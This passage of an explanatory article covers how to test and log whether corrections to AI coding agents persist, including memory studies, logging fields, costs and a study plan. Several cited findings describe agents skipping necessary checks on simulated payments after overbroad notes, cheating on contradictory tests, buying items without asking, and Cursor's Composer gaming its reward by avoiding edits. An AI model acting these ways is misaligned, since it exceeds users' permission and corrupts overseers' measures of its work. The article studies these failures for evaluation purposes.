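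The bias can also make a useful correction look ineffective. If the developer is in the middle of a difficult migration, the next day's tasks will be hard too, and the agent may do badly again even though the correction helped.

Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, measured how much of an agent's recovery from failure is due to luck. They took 185 tasks that an agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B had failed and gave it each task again on three occasions, with up to two attempts each time. One version of the agent just tried again, while the other analyzed its failed attempt and trained a small add-on to its weights with the lesson. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

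| Tasks solved | No lesson | With a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| On the first occasion | 42 | 52 |
| On the first two | 22 | 40 |
| On all three | 18 | 35 |

The agent solved 52 tasks with lessons and 42 without them, so crediting the lessons with all 52 repairs would overstate their effect. The lessons had a larger effect on whether the agent kept solving a task. Most of that gain came from GAIA, a set of research questions, where the agent solved 20 tasks on all three occasions with a lesson and 7 without. On command-line tasks, it did so for 7 with a lesson and 6 without. These lessons came from the agent's own analysis, but the same comparison would work for a user's correction.

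### Withholding corrections at random

The developer's software could flip a coin each time she corrects the agent. The correction always stays in the current conversation, so she gets the help she asked for, but the software saves it to memory only on heads. In the example above, failures would fall from 43 to 20 percent whether the coin landed heads or tails. The difference between the two groups would be zero, which is the right answer.

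If she doesn't want to lose any corrections, the software can delay storing the tails corrections by two weeks and compare the groups during that time. Either way, the agent must not save its own copy of a withheld correction, and two corrections about the same habit should share one coin flip. If she repeats a withheld correction, the software should keep the original assignment and count the repetition as an outcome. Corrections that prevent serious harm should be stored immediately and left out of the experiment.

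Whether one person can run such a test depends on which outcome they measure. By the formula given earlier, detecting a fall in the overall failure rate from 20 to 15 percent takes about 900 tasks in each group. But a correction about skipped tests should mostly affect how often the agent skips tests. If storing corrections cuts the recurrence of the specific mistake from 50 to 20 percent, detecting the drop takes about 36 corrections in each group, with one relevant later task for each.

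If corrections aren't assigned at random, the next best comparison is with matched tasks on which the agent made the same kind of mistake and nobody corrected it. Both groups start from a bad result, so regression to the mean affects both. The match is never perfect, because users tend to correct the mistakes they care about and leave others uncorrected.

### Changing the request mid-task

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested corrections made in conversation on 165 web tasks, such as shopping and finding directions. They rewrote each request so that it lacked a necessary detail, contained a wrong one or included an unwanted constraint. The agent started on the altered request and received a correction 60 percent of the way through its original course of action. In a matched run, it received no correction. Zou and colleagues scored both runs against what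 the user finally wanted.

| Tasks solved, out of 165 | Opus 4.5, no message | Opus 4.5, message | Mistral Large 3, no message | Mistral Large 3, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail added | 22 | 91 | 14 | 36 |
| Wrong detail corrected | 4 | 89 | 4 | 29 |
| Constraint withdrawn | 50 | 85 | 21 | 32 |

The matched runs matter most in the last row. Opus 4.5 solved 85 tasks after the user withdrew a constraint, but it would have solved 50 without being told. It also failed six tasks that it had solved in the matched run. The interruption could have caused those failures, or they could be ordinary variation between runs. A null test comparing two uninterrupted runs would help to tell which.

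Agents that did not succeed within about ten actions of the message usually never did. In one failed run, the user changed the starting point of a journey, but the agent left the old address in the form and reported the travel time from the wrong place. An apology or a promise in the agent's reply is therefore poor evidence that a correction worked.

These figures measure whether an agent can use information it needs, but not how much is lost by giving that information late. Measuring that loss would take a third run with the right request from the start.

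### Persistence and transfer

Storing a correction doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected 142 cases in which a coding agent had gone against a correction, all from one person's work over about two months. It set aside 19 tasks with 29 checks on preferences, such as cleaning up temporary files, and gave the tasks to six models with prompts that didn't mention the preferences.

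| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0, a memory product | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules, with a checker applying explicit criteria | 70.1% |

In the first row, agents followed almost a third of the preferences without any record of them. A corrected agent that behaves well on the next task may therefore have learned nothing, and a user would miss this. The last row is from the system that Zhou and colleagues built, and all the checks reflect one person's habits.

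In a larger test, simulated users corrected agents on a set of learning tasks. The agents then did new tasks without corrections, and what they had stored was frozen so that new corrections wouldn't get mixed up with the old ones. On ClawArena, a benchmark of changing work situations, GPT-5.6 Luna violated a preference in 99.8 percent of rounds without memory, 83.1 percent with Mem0 and 34.7 percent with TellOnce.

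The same problem arose in coding tasks where the simulated user kept giving feedback. TellOnce raised GPT-5.6 Sol's final score from 62.8 to 68.2, but the score of its first submission, before any new feedback, rose only from 37.0 to 38.6. The first submission is the cleaner measure of what carried over, and its gain of 1.6 points on 49 tasks is small enough to be noise.

A lesson should also help with related tasks the agent has never seen. Kansal and colleagues trained 28 lessons on failures at GAIA's easiest level and tested them on 86 harder questions. The success rate rose from 40.7 to 51.2 percent, while a second attempt without lessons would have raised it to 43 percent. The agent did worse with a lesson meant for a different kind of task than with no lesson.

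### Overreach

Agents can also apply a correction more broadly than the user intended. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had agents do small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me", and the agent wrote a note. In a new session with that note loaded, the agent faced a simulated high-stakes task, such as a payment run that included an unverified account.

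Without a note, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1 percent of the time. With a note, Sonnet did so in 66 to 81 percent of sessions and Opus in 35 to 58 percent, depending on the set of tasks. Judges rated 93 percent of 599 notes as broader than what the user had said. But when the original transcript replaced the note, the agents still acted unsafely 10 to 60 percent of the time, so careless note-writing is only part of the cause, and the agents also read too much into what the user had said.

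In another experiment, closer to the developer's problem, Liang and colleagues had agents repair outdated tests, which was the right thing to do, and keep notes on how they did it. They then gave the agents coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so the agents could pass only by cheating. With the notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29 to 74 percent, while Fable 5's barely changed.

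These sessions were simulations, and each loaded only the memory under study, so the rates may not carry over to an agent with hundreds of notes. The sessions still show why a test of a correction, like FGSE's test of a lesson, needs tasks designed to expose overuse. Reading the notes can't replace such tasks, because a note's breadth didn't consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions.

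Some stored corrections were never made by the user. In a case from *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026), an assistant recommended audiobooks read by their authors, and the user changed the subject. The memory system recorded the recommendation as the user's preference, and all four agents tested later bought an audiobook on that basis without asking.

### Revising and forgetting over months

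Users change their minds, so a later correction often has to replace an earlier one. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied claims that an agent had accepted from a user and saved, and found that telling the agent to edit its notes worked better than taking the claim back in conversation. Two turns of editing cut the later failure rate from 35.3 to 29.9 percent in one harness and from 36.5 to 30.9 percent in another, even though about three quarters of the claims were still in the notes.

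Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, tested revision over longer periods. They simulated ten people talking to an assistant for a week, a month or a quarter, with an average of 1,991 sessions per person in the longest version. Over the quarter, 37 percent of the changes to what the assistant should remember were updates or deletions. The score for each answer penalizes outdated information:

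score = max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *A*))

*P* is the share of currently valid items that the answer includes, *A* is the share of outdated items that it leaves out, and *λ* is the share of all checked items that are outdated. Suppose an answer should include four valid items and leave out two outdated ones. If it includes all four valid items and one outdated item, it scores 1 − (2/6)(1 − 0.5) = 0.83.

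On questions that asked for stored information, the average score of six memory systems fell from 57 out of 100 after a week to 29 after a quarter. Across all three kinds of question (maximum 300 points), the penalty for outdated information grew from 18.2 to 29.5 points. For models that read the conversations directly, without a memory system, the penalty shrank from 32.6 to 17.8 points because the longer history no longer fit in their context, so they lost valid and outdated information alike. Counting only outdated answers would have made this look like an improvement.

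*DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong et al., 2026) scored each stage of memory separately for 20 models to find where corrections get lost, using 50,961 simulated sessions. When given the right memories, the models answered 79 to 96 percent of questions correctly. When they had to build and search their own memory, open models averaged 47.7 percent and commercial models 57.4 percent. The models stored less than a fifth of what they should have, and about 80 percent of their deletions were wrong.

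Most corrections are rules about how the agent should work, such as its role and methods. Models captured these rules better than other memories, and about twice as well as facts about the user. Both benchmarks use generated conversations with known right answers, but real users don't provide such answers.

### Training on live feedback

With most commercial models, months pass between a user's complaint and a new version. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has cut this to hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how the company trains Tab, its autocomplete model, on whether users accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and showing nothing earns zero. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for a suggestion is

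0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model should make a suggestion only when *p* is above 25 percent. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1 percent (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Users benefited from seeing fewer bad suggestions, but they got hardly any more good ones.

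Cursor later applied the method to its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company turned users' responses into rewards, retrained the Composer model, checked it against a set of evaluations and released it, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, which compares versions on separate groups of users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. The post gives no margins of error. Responses were also 10.3 percent faster, which could have pleased users even if the code was no better.

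In such a product, user corrections become part of the process that updates the model. If the developer corrected Composer in the morning and it did better in the afternoon, the cause could be her message, a stored note, a new version or luck. She couldn't isolate the effect of her own feedback on the weights, because each round of training uses billions of tokens from many users. Cursor could measure the effect of everyone's feedback by keeping a random group of users on an old version for several weeks. To separate the effect of the feedback from that of the extra training, Cursor could also train a control version on the same sessions with the rewards shuffled.

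Training a model on user responses can also make those responses a less reliable measure of its behavior. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. During that period, complaints about bad edits could have fallen simply because the model was making fewer edits.

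### Why a falling correction rate can mislead

The number of user corrections is a reasonable measure of an agent's quality if the user never changes. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user with fixed rules work through 109 coding tasks with seven models. They counted each explicit correction as 1 and each hint as 0.2. Opus 4.8 had the lowest average total, 1.38 per task, and solved 63 percent of tasks. MiniMax-2.7 had the highest, 2.17, and solved 40 percent. Across the seven models, the correlation between this measure and success was −0.92.

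Real users adapt, so their correction rate can fall even if the agent has learned nothing. The developer may learn to write "run the tests" in every request, give up and run the tests herself, or check less of the agent's work as she comes to trust it. Changes in the user can also raise the rate, as may have happened with the interrupts in Vanik's logs.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found signs of such changes in almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share their logs. Users pushed back against the agent in 45.7 percent of turns and interrupted it in 4.5 percent. They kept 65.0 percent of the agent's lines in sessions where it wrote virtually all the committed code, compared with 55.9 percent when they wrote some of the code themselves. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share could reflect better code or less scrutiny. Sessions in which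 the agent wrote nearly everything also rose from under 20 percent to over 50 percent of the total in eight months, so the overall share of lines kept could have risen over that period without any change in the agents.

The correction rate can also fall because frustrated users quit. Suppose 80 users correct 10 percent of an agent's turns and 20 frustrated users correct 40 percent, with everyone equally active. The overall rate is 16 percent. If the frustrated users quit, it drops to 10 percent, even though the agent hasn't changed. Abandoned sessions that go unrecorded similarly inflate success ratings. The average success rating in SWE-chat was 73.2 out of 100, but Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would be 58.6 if a fifth of all sessions had been abandoned without appearing in the data and each counted as zero.

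The rate also depends on what counts as a correction. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) instructs its judge model to count questions in which the user doubts the agent's choice, but not new information the agent couldn't have had. A looser rule or a different judge would give a different rate for the same sessions.

A better outcome to measure is the corrected behavior itself, checked on every task or a random sample, whether or not the user complained. If the developer stopped mentioning skipped tests in October, the command history of her sessions can show whether the agent now runs the tests or she runs them herself.

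## What to log

The log should have at least one field for each possible cause of a behavior change that someone may later want to tell apart from the others, because nobody can look up a setting, such as a session's reasoning effort, if the log left it out. If a field stayed the same while the agent's behavior changed, the cause it tracks becomes less likely. If the field changed too, the date of that change shows whether it happened early enough to have affected the behavior.

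The table shows what the developer could record for one session. All the values are invented.

| Field | Example | Rival explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Session number and times | 1127; 4 December 2026, 14:05–14:31 UTC | The session came before the change; sessions are missing |
| Model requested and returned | claude-opus-5; claude-opus-5 | An alias moved, or the provider rerouted the request |
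| Backend identifier | None returned | The provider changed its servers or settings |
| Route | Anthropic's API, direct | A reseller or cloud company served something else |
| Reasoning effort and sampling | High; temperature 1 | A setting changed |
| Harness version | Claude Code 2.1.335 | A harness update |
| Hashes of system prompt and tool definitions | 7c1e04; b04d91 | An unannounced change to instructions or tools |
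| Memory version before and after | 3fa9c2; 88d27b | A memory edit |
| Text retrieved from memory | Three notes, saved in full | The relevant note never reached the model |
| Corrections | 14:22, the developer: "run the tests before you finish"; saved to memory | The correction changed the behavior |
| Task type | Bug fix, billing project, medium difficulty | The work became harder or different |
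| Outcome | Tests skipped at first, run after the correction; code merged | (This is what the other fields should explain) |
| Judge | Model version and hash of the scoring prompt | The scoring changed |

The log should record the returned model and the effort setting for every request, because both can change within a session. Subagents may run on another model, and since September OpenAI has let developers change GPT-6 Astra's effort mid-conversation. The log should also record each setting's actual value instead of "default", since providers change defaults.

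A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing a single character gives a different code. Comparing hashes shows that a prompt changed but not how, so the developer also needs one copy of each distinct version. System prompts often contain the date or a folder name, which the developer should remove before hashing. Otherwise, the date alone will change the hash every day.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex already log each session's model name, user messages, visible output, tool calls and tool results, all with timestamps and token counts. Its list of logged events doesn't include the system prompt or tool definitions. A user could capture these by passing requests through a small proxy program that runs on their own computer and saves a copy.

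She should choose the task type from the opening request, before she knows how the session went. Otherwise she may label tasks as hard because the agent failed them. Half a dozen types would be more useful to her than a detailed scheme. *Trace2Eval* (2026) sorted 14,603 real coding traces with a 171-category scheme, but at 20 tasks a week she would collect only about six per category in a year.

Corrections need an author because colleagues may have different standards, and because memory systems sometimes record an agent's own suggestion as the user's wish.

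### Model names and backend identifiers

Anthropic promises not to alter a snapshot's weights or configuration. OpenAI moved its chat-latest alias again on 24 November. Google Cloud's auto-updated aliases always point to the latest stable model.

Even when a model name isn't an alias, a different model can answer the request. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it on 8 October. Since then, it has sent requests for that name to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced the switch, but a team that logged only the name it requested would see a single model throughout its logs. If the API response includes the name of the model that answered, logging that name too would reveal the change.

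Some APIs also return a code for the state of the backend. OpenAI calls it system_fingerprint and advises developers to use it to monitor backend changes, since identical requests may get different answers even with the same random seed. xAI's documentation, in a copy published as Apidog's *Fingerprint*, says its code changes whenever model parameters, server settings or infrastructure change. The developer Vincent Schmalbach notes that a new code doesn't reveal what changed, and that the field can be empty. A new code is still a reason to rerun tests.

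OpenAI's responses can also include the service tier that handled the request, which may differ from the tier the customer asked for. Both tiers are worth saving.

### Keeping every past state of memory

Running a frozen copy of an agent requires its memory from the time it was frozen. Ding and colleagues call rollback, which would restore that memory, the rarest capability in the research on persistent agents, which has concentrated on storing and retrieving information. If an agent keeps its memory in text files, ordinary version control is enough to restore earlier versions.

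The developer can put the memory folder and her personal instruction file in a private Git repository. A script saves a version at the start and end of each session and writes both version codes into the session record. Her team's instruction file is already under version control, so she only has to note its version. She also needs a copy of any file the IT department installs. To restore the agent of 4 December, she copies that day's files into a separate folder and starts the agent there, which leaves her current memory unchanged.

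If two agents share a memory folder and run at the same time, the difference between one session's starting and ending versions may include the other's notes. Saving a version after every write, labeled with the session number, separates the two sessions' notes. The label also preserves what Ding and colleagues call provenance, meaning the source, time and processing that produced a piece of stored information.

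For memory products that use a database, the backup has to include the versions of the embedding model and ranking settings along with the records, because updating either one can change the search results even when the records stay the same. The developer should occasionally restore an old state and check that a known query returns the same text as before.

Restoring an agent's memory doesn't undo what the agent did while it had the other memory. The code it merged and the messages it sent remain, so testers have to reset the project separately.

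### Reference tasks and a change record

Everyday sessions show how the agent performs on current work, but that work keeps changing. A fixed set of reference tasks, run every week from the same project state and the same frozen memory, removes this source of variation. Any change in the results must then come from the model, how it is served, its settings, the harness or chance. Running the set again with the current memory shows whether changes to the memory also affect the results.

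The tasks should resemble the developer's real work. *Trace2Eval* selected 129 tasks to match the mix of requests in its traces, and found that SWE-bench has a much larger share of debugging tasks. She could do the same on a smaller scale by counting the task types in her last three months of sessions and choosing 20 tasks in the same proportions. At least one task should involve resuming a session after an hour's pause, because the caching bug of spring 2026 appeared in such sessions.

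She will eventually have to replace tasks that become too easy or no longer represent her work. If she runs the old and new sets side by side for several weeks, she can see how their scores relate and continue the series. She should also hold back a few tasks for the first several months. If scores rise on the regular tasks but the agent does no better than the earlier version on the held-back ones, it may have learned the regular tasks from training or stray notes.

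She should also keep the raw outputs of every run for later re-scoring.

A change record lists every change that might have affected the agent, with the dates it was announced and reached the user. Here is part of one that a team using several providers could have kept this autumn, based on Google's and OpenAI's changelogs.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Measures it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Google's new Antigravity agent edits files by line range instead of rewriting them, and has its own search tools | Size of edits; number of shell commands |
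| 30 October | OpenAI's Agents API starts condensing long conversations in the background by default | Token use; memory of earlier steps |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 changes how OpenAI's API keeps earlier reasoning when a developer edits the start of a conversation | Repeated work after such edits |
| 24 November | OpenAI points chat-latest at a new snapshot | Scores from a judge called by that name |

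The last column is most useful if someone fills it in before looking at the results. The record should also include the user's own changes, such as a new project, a new colleague or a reworded instruction file. Providers can edit their changelogs, so it helps to save a copy of each page.

### What this costs

The largest expense is running the reference tasks. The website of SyFI's *TraceLab*, the University of Washington project behind the paper by Zhu and colleagues, publishes token counts for tens of thousands of real requests. An average request to Claude Code reads 1.38 million tokens from the cache, counting the same text again at each step. It also adds about 69,000 tokens outside the cache and generates 5,400. At the prices for Opus 4.8 that Zhu and colleagues recorded in June, this costs

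1.38 × $0.50 + 0.069 × $6.25 + 0.0054 × $25 = $1.26

An average Codex request, at the price OpenAI set for GPT-6.1 Sol in September, costs

1.18 × $0.10 + 0.046 × $2.50 + 0.0037 × $10 = $0.27

The table assumes 20 sessions and 20 reference runs a week.

| Item | Basis | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Session logs | About 100,000 tokens of text per session | Less than half a gigabyte |
| Memory versions | Two 25-kilobyte copies per session | About 50 megabytes |
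| Re-scoring every session once | GPT-6 Luna as the judge, at 1 cent per session | $11 |
| Reference tasks | 1,040 runs | $1,310 with Opus 4.8; $280 with GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Change record | 15 minutes a week | 13 hours |

These are rough figures. Session logs will be larger once they include formatting, and reference tasks harder than an average request will cost more. A stronger judge also raises the cost, to about 21 cents per session with GPT-6.1 Sol.

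Twenty runs a week won't detect a small change quickly, but they provide a baseline. When the developer suspects a change, she can run a larger batch at once. The 195 runs per version calculated earlier for detecting a 12-point drop in skipped tests would cost roughly $245 per version with Opus 4.8.

### What users cannot log

A provider can add instructions to a request after it leaves the user's computer, and the user never receives a copy. The user also doesn't know which server handled the request. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study, where they had no data from inside the companies and could only infer how the companies schedule requests, manage caches and route traffic.

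Reasoning is largely hidden as well. Claude Code and Codex encrypt the reasoning text in their logs. Codex reports how many tokens the model used for reasoning, but Claude Code counts them only in the total output. If a product shows a summary of the reasoning, a change in the summary could come from the software that writes it rather than from the reasoning itself.

The cheap identity tests described earlier are also becoming harder to run. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log probabilities or allow a custom temperature, and Google deprecated its temperature setting in July.

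Token counts can sometimes reveal a serving change. Suppose one step of a session has 10 tokens of old text and 2 of new text, the model writes 4 tokens, and the next step adds 1. If the server has cached the model's output, the next step has 16 cached tokens and 1 new one. If the server has to process the output again, the next step has 12 cached tokens and 5 new ones. Zhu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 mostly followed the first pattern and GPT-5.5 the second.

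They think the difference reflects how OpenAI's servers share cached data, but they can't confirm this. It doesn't mean the newer model behaved differently. A team that used the new-token count to measure how much text its users and tools supplied would have seen a jump when it switched models, even if the amount of text had stayed the same.

### Common names for the fields

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, and its conventions for generative AI give the log fields shared names. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for the requested and returned model, sampling settings, agent version, system instructions, tool definitions, retrieved documents, reasoning token counts and evaluation scores. It has no fields for reasoning effort, memory version, task type, user corrections or the judge's version, so the developer would have to add them.

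The conventions are still changing. They have moved to a separate repository, and according to *Generative AI semantic conventions*, OpenTelemetry no longer maintains the old page. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, reports that the new repository marks the conventions as "Development" and that they now cover memory operations.

Each record should include the version of the naming conventions it follows, because a renamed field can look like a change in the agent's behavior. For example, OpenTelemetry replaced a field for prompt tokens with one for input tokens. A chart that still read the old field would drop to zero after the update.

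Standard logging tools may also omit what a study of drift needs. OpenTelemetry recommends leaving out the full details of tool definitions by default because they can be large, and it lets logging tools shorten messages. It also warns that the recorded provider may not be the company that supplied the model, so anyone using a reseller should log the server address too.

### What shared agent logs contain

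TraceLab is one of the few public collections of logs from everyday agent use. Its second release covers 8,058 sessions and 665,453 model calls from 52 people, between 23 September 2025 and 24 July 2026. Each row records the model, token counts, tool names, timing and message sizes. SyFI removes prompts, replies, tool inputs, file paths and identities before anyone shares a row.

This is enough to study whether agents have become slower or call more tools, but not whether they work more carefully, because the rows don't show whether a test passed, the user complained or the task succeeded. SyFI's list of shared fields also doesn't include the harness version, reasoning effort or memory, so a researcher who found a change in the number of tool calls couldn't tell these causes apart.

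The mix of models and users also shifts. Opus 4.8 made up 7.7 percent of the Claude data in the release that ended in June and 46.4 percent in the one that ended in July. Over the same period, the average Claude output per step rose from 690 to 840 tokens, and the number of Claude users rose from 37 to 46. The longer output may come from the new model, the new users, or both. A fairer comparison would follow the same users before and after each of them switched models.

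A few long sessions also dominate the averages. In the earlier release, the average session cost $9.70 and the median $0.61. One person's unusual project could therefore move the average for a whole month, so confidence intervals should group sessions by user.

### Missing logs

Lost logs bias a comparison if the missing sessions differ from the rest. Suppose an agent fails in 20 of 100 sessions, and six of those failures crash the program before it saves a log. The saved logs then contain 14 failures in 94 sessions, or 15 percent. If a harness update makes the program save logs after a crash, the recorded failure rate rises to 20 percent even though the agent hasn't changed.

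Logs go missing for other reasons too. Automatic deletion removed most of Vanik's January logs. People may also delete sessions that contain passwords or embarrassing mistakes, or work on a second computer that saves its logs elsewhere.

The developer can detect most gaps by writing a numbered record as soon as a session starts and completing it at the end. An incomplete record then marks a lost session. She can also compare her totals with the provider's usage figures. To find the range of possible failure rates, she can count every lost session first as a success and then as a failure, which gives 14 to 20 percent in the example.

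### Privacy, retention and the law

Full session logs can contain source code, passwords, customer data and messages from colleagues. The developer can delete the text of everyday sessions after scoring it, and keep only the counts, hashes, version codes and scores. If the reference tasks contain no personal or confidential data, she can keep their outputs indefinitely so that they can be re-scored later.

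A record of who corrected the agent, and how often, could be used to judge colleagues' work, so they should know about it and agree on who can see it. Replacing names with codes helps little in a team of four. Version control also keeps deleted notes in older versions. If someone has a right to have their data removed, the developer has to remove it from the history and backups as well, and record that she can no longer restore those states exactly.

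Some organizations will soon have a legal duty to keep logs. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Systems used to select job applicants are high-risk, but ordinary coding assistants would not normally be. The EU postponed this duty through a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

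The EU AI Act covers an Annex III system on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A company that replaces the model in its hiring agent in 2028 may therefore need a good record of changes to decide whether the law applies.

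The required logs would help only partly with questions about drift. They must make it possible to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. But Article 12 gives a minimum list of contents only for certain biometric systems, and that list doesn't include the model or memory version. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces the rule that providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, subject to data protection law. Organizations that use a system have the same minimum, according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide. A company that deleted its logs after six months could not run the interrupted time series described earlier, which needed 40 weeks of data on each side of a change.

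### A study plan

With these records in place, the developer can decide how to analyze the next model change before it happens.

| Decision | Plan |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the agent skip the project's tests more or less often after the next default model change, and is the model or its memory responsible? |
| Main measure | Share of runs in which the agent ran no tests after its last edit, taken from the command history |
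| Smallest change that matters | 12 percentage points |
| Versions | Old and new model, each with the memory from the day before the switch and from eight weeks later; same harness and effort |
| Runs | 20 reference tasks, ten runs of each per version, in random order during the eighth week |
| Null test | A second set of 200 runs with the old model and old memory |
| Missing runs | Repeat runs that fail because of an API error and report how many there were; count other lost runs both ways |
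| Everyday sessions | Plot the weekly rate beside the change record, but don't use it to assign a cause |
| Decision rule | A 95 percent interval that excludes zero counts as an effect; one that includes zero but stays within 12 points counts as no important effect; anything else is unresolved |

The plan takes 1,000 runs, or about $1,260 if both models cost as much as Opus 4.8. Its conclusions will apply to these 20 tasks. With 200 runs per version, it can reliably detect an interaction between model and memory only if the interaction is at least about 17 points. The developer should save the plan in her repository before the first run and record any later departure from it, with the date and reason.
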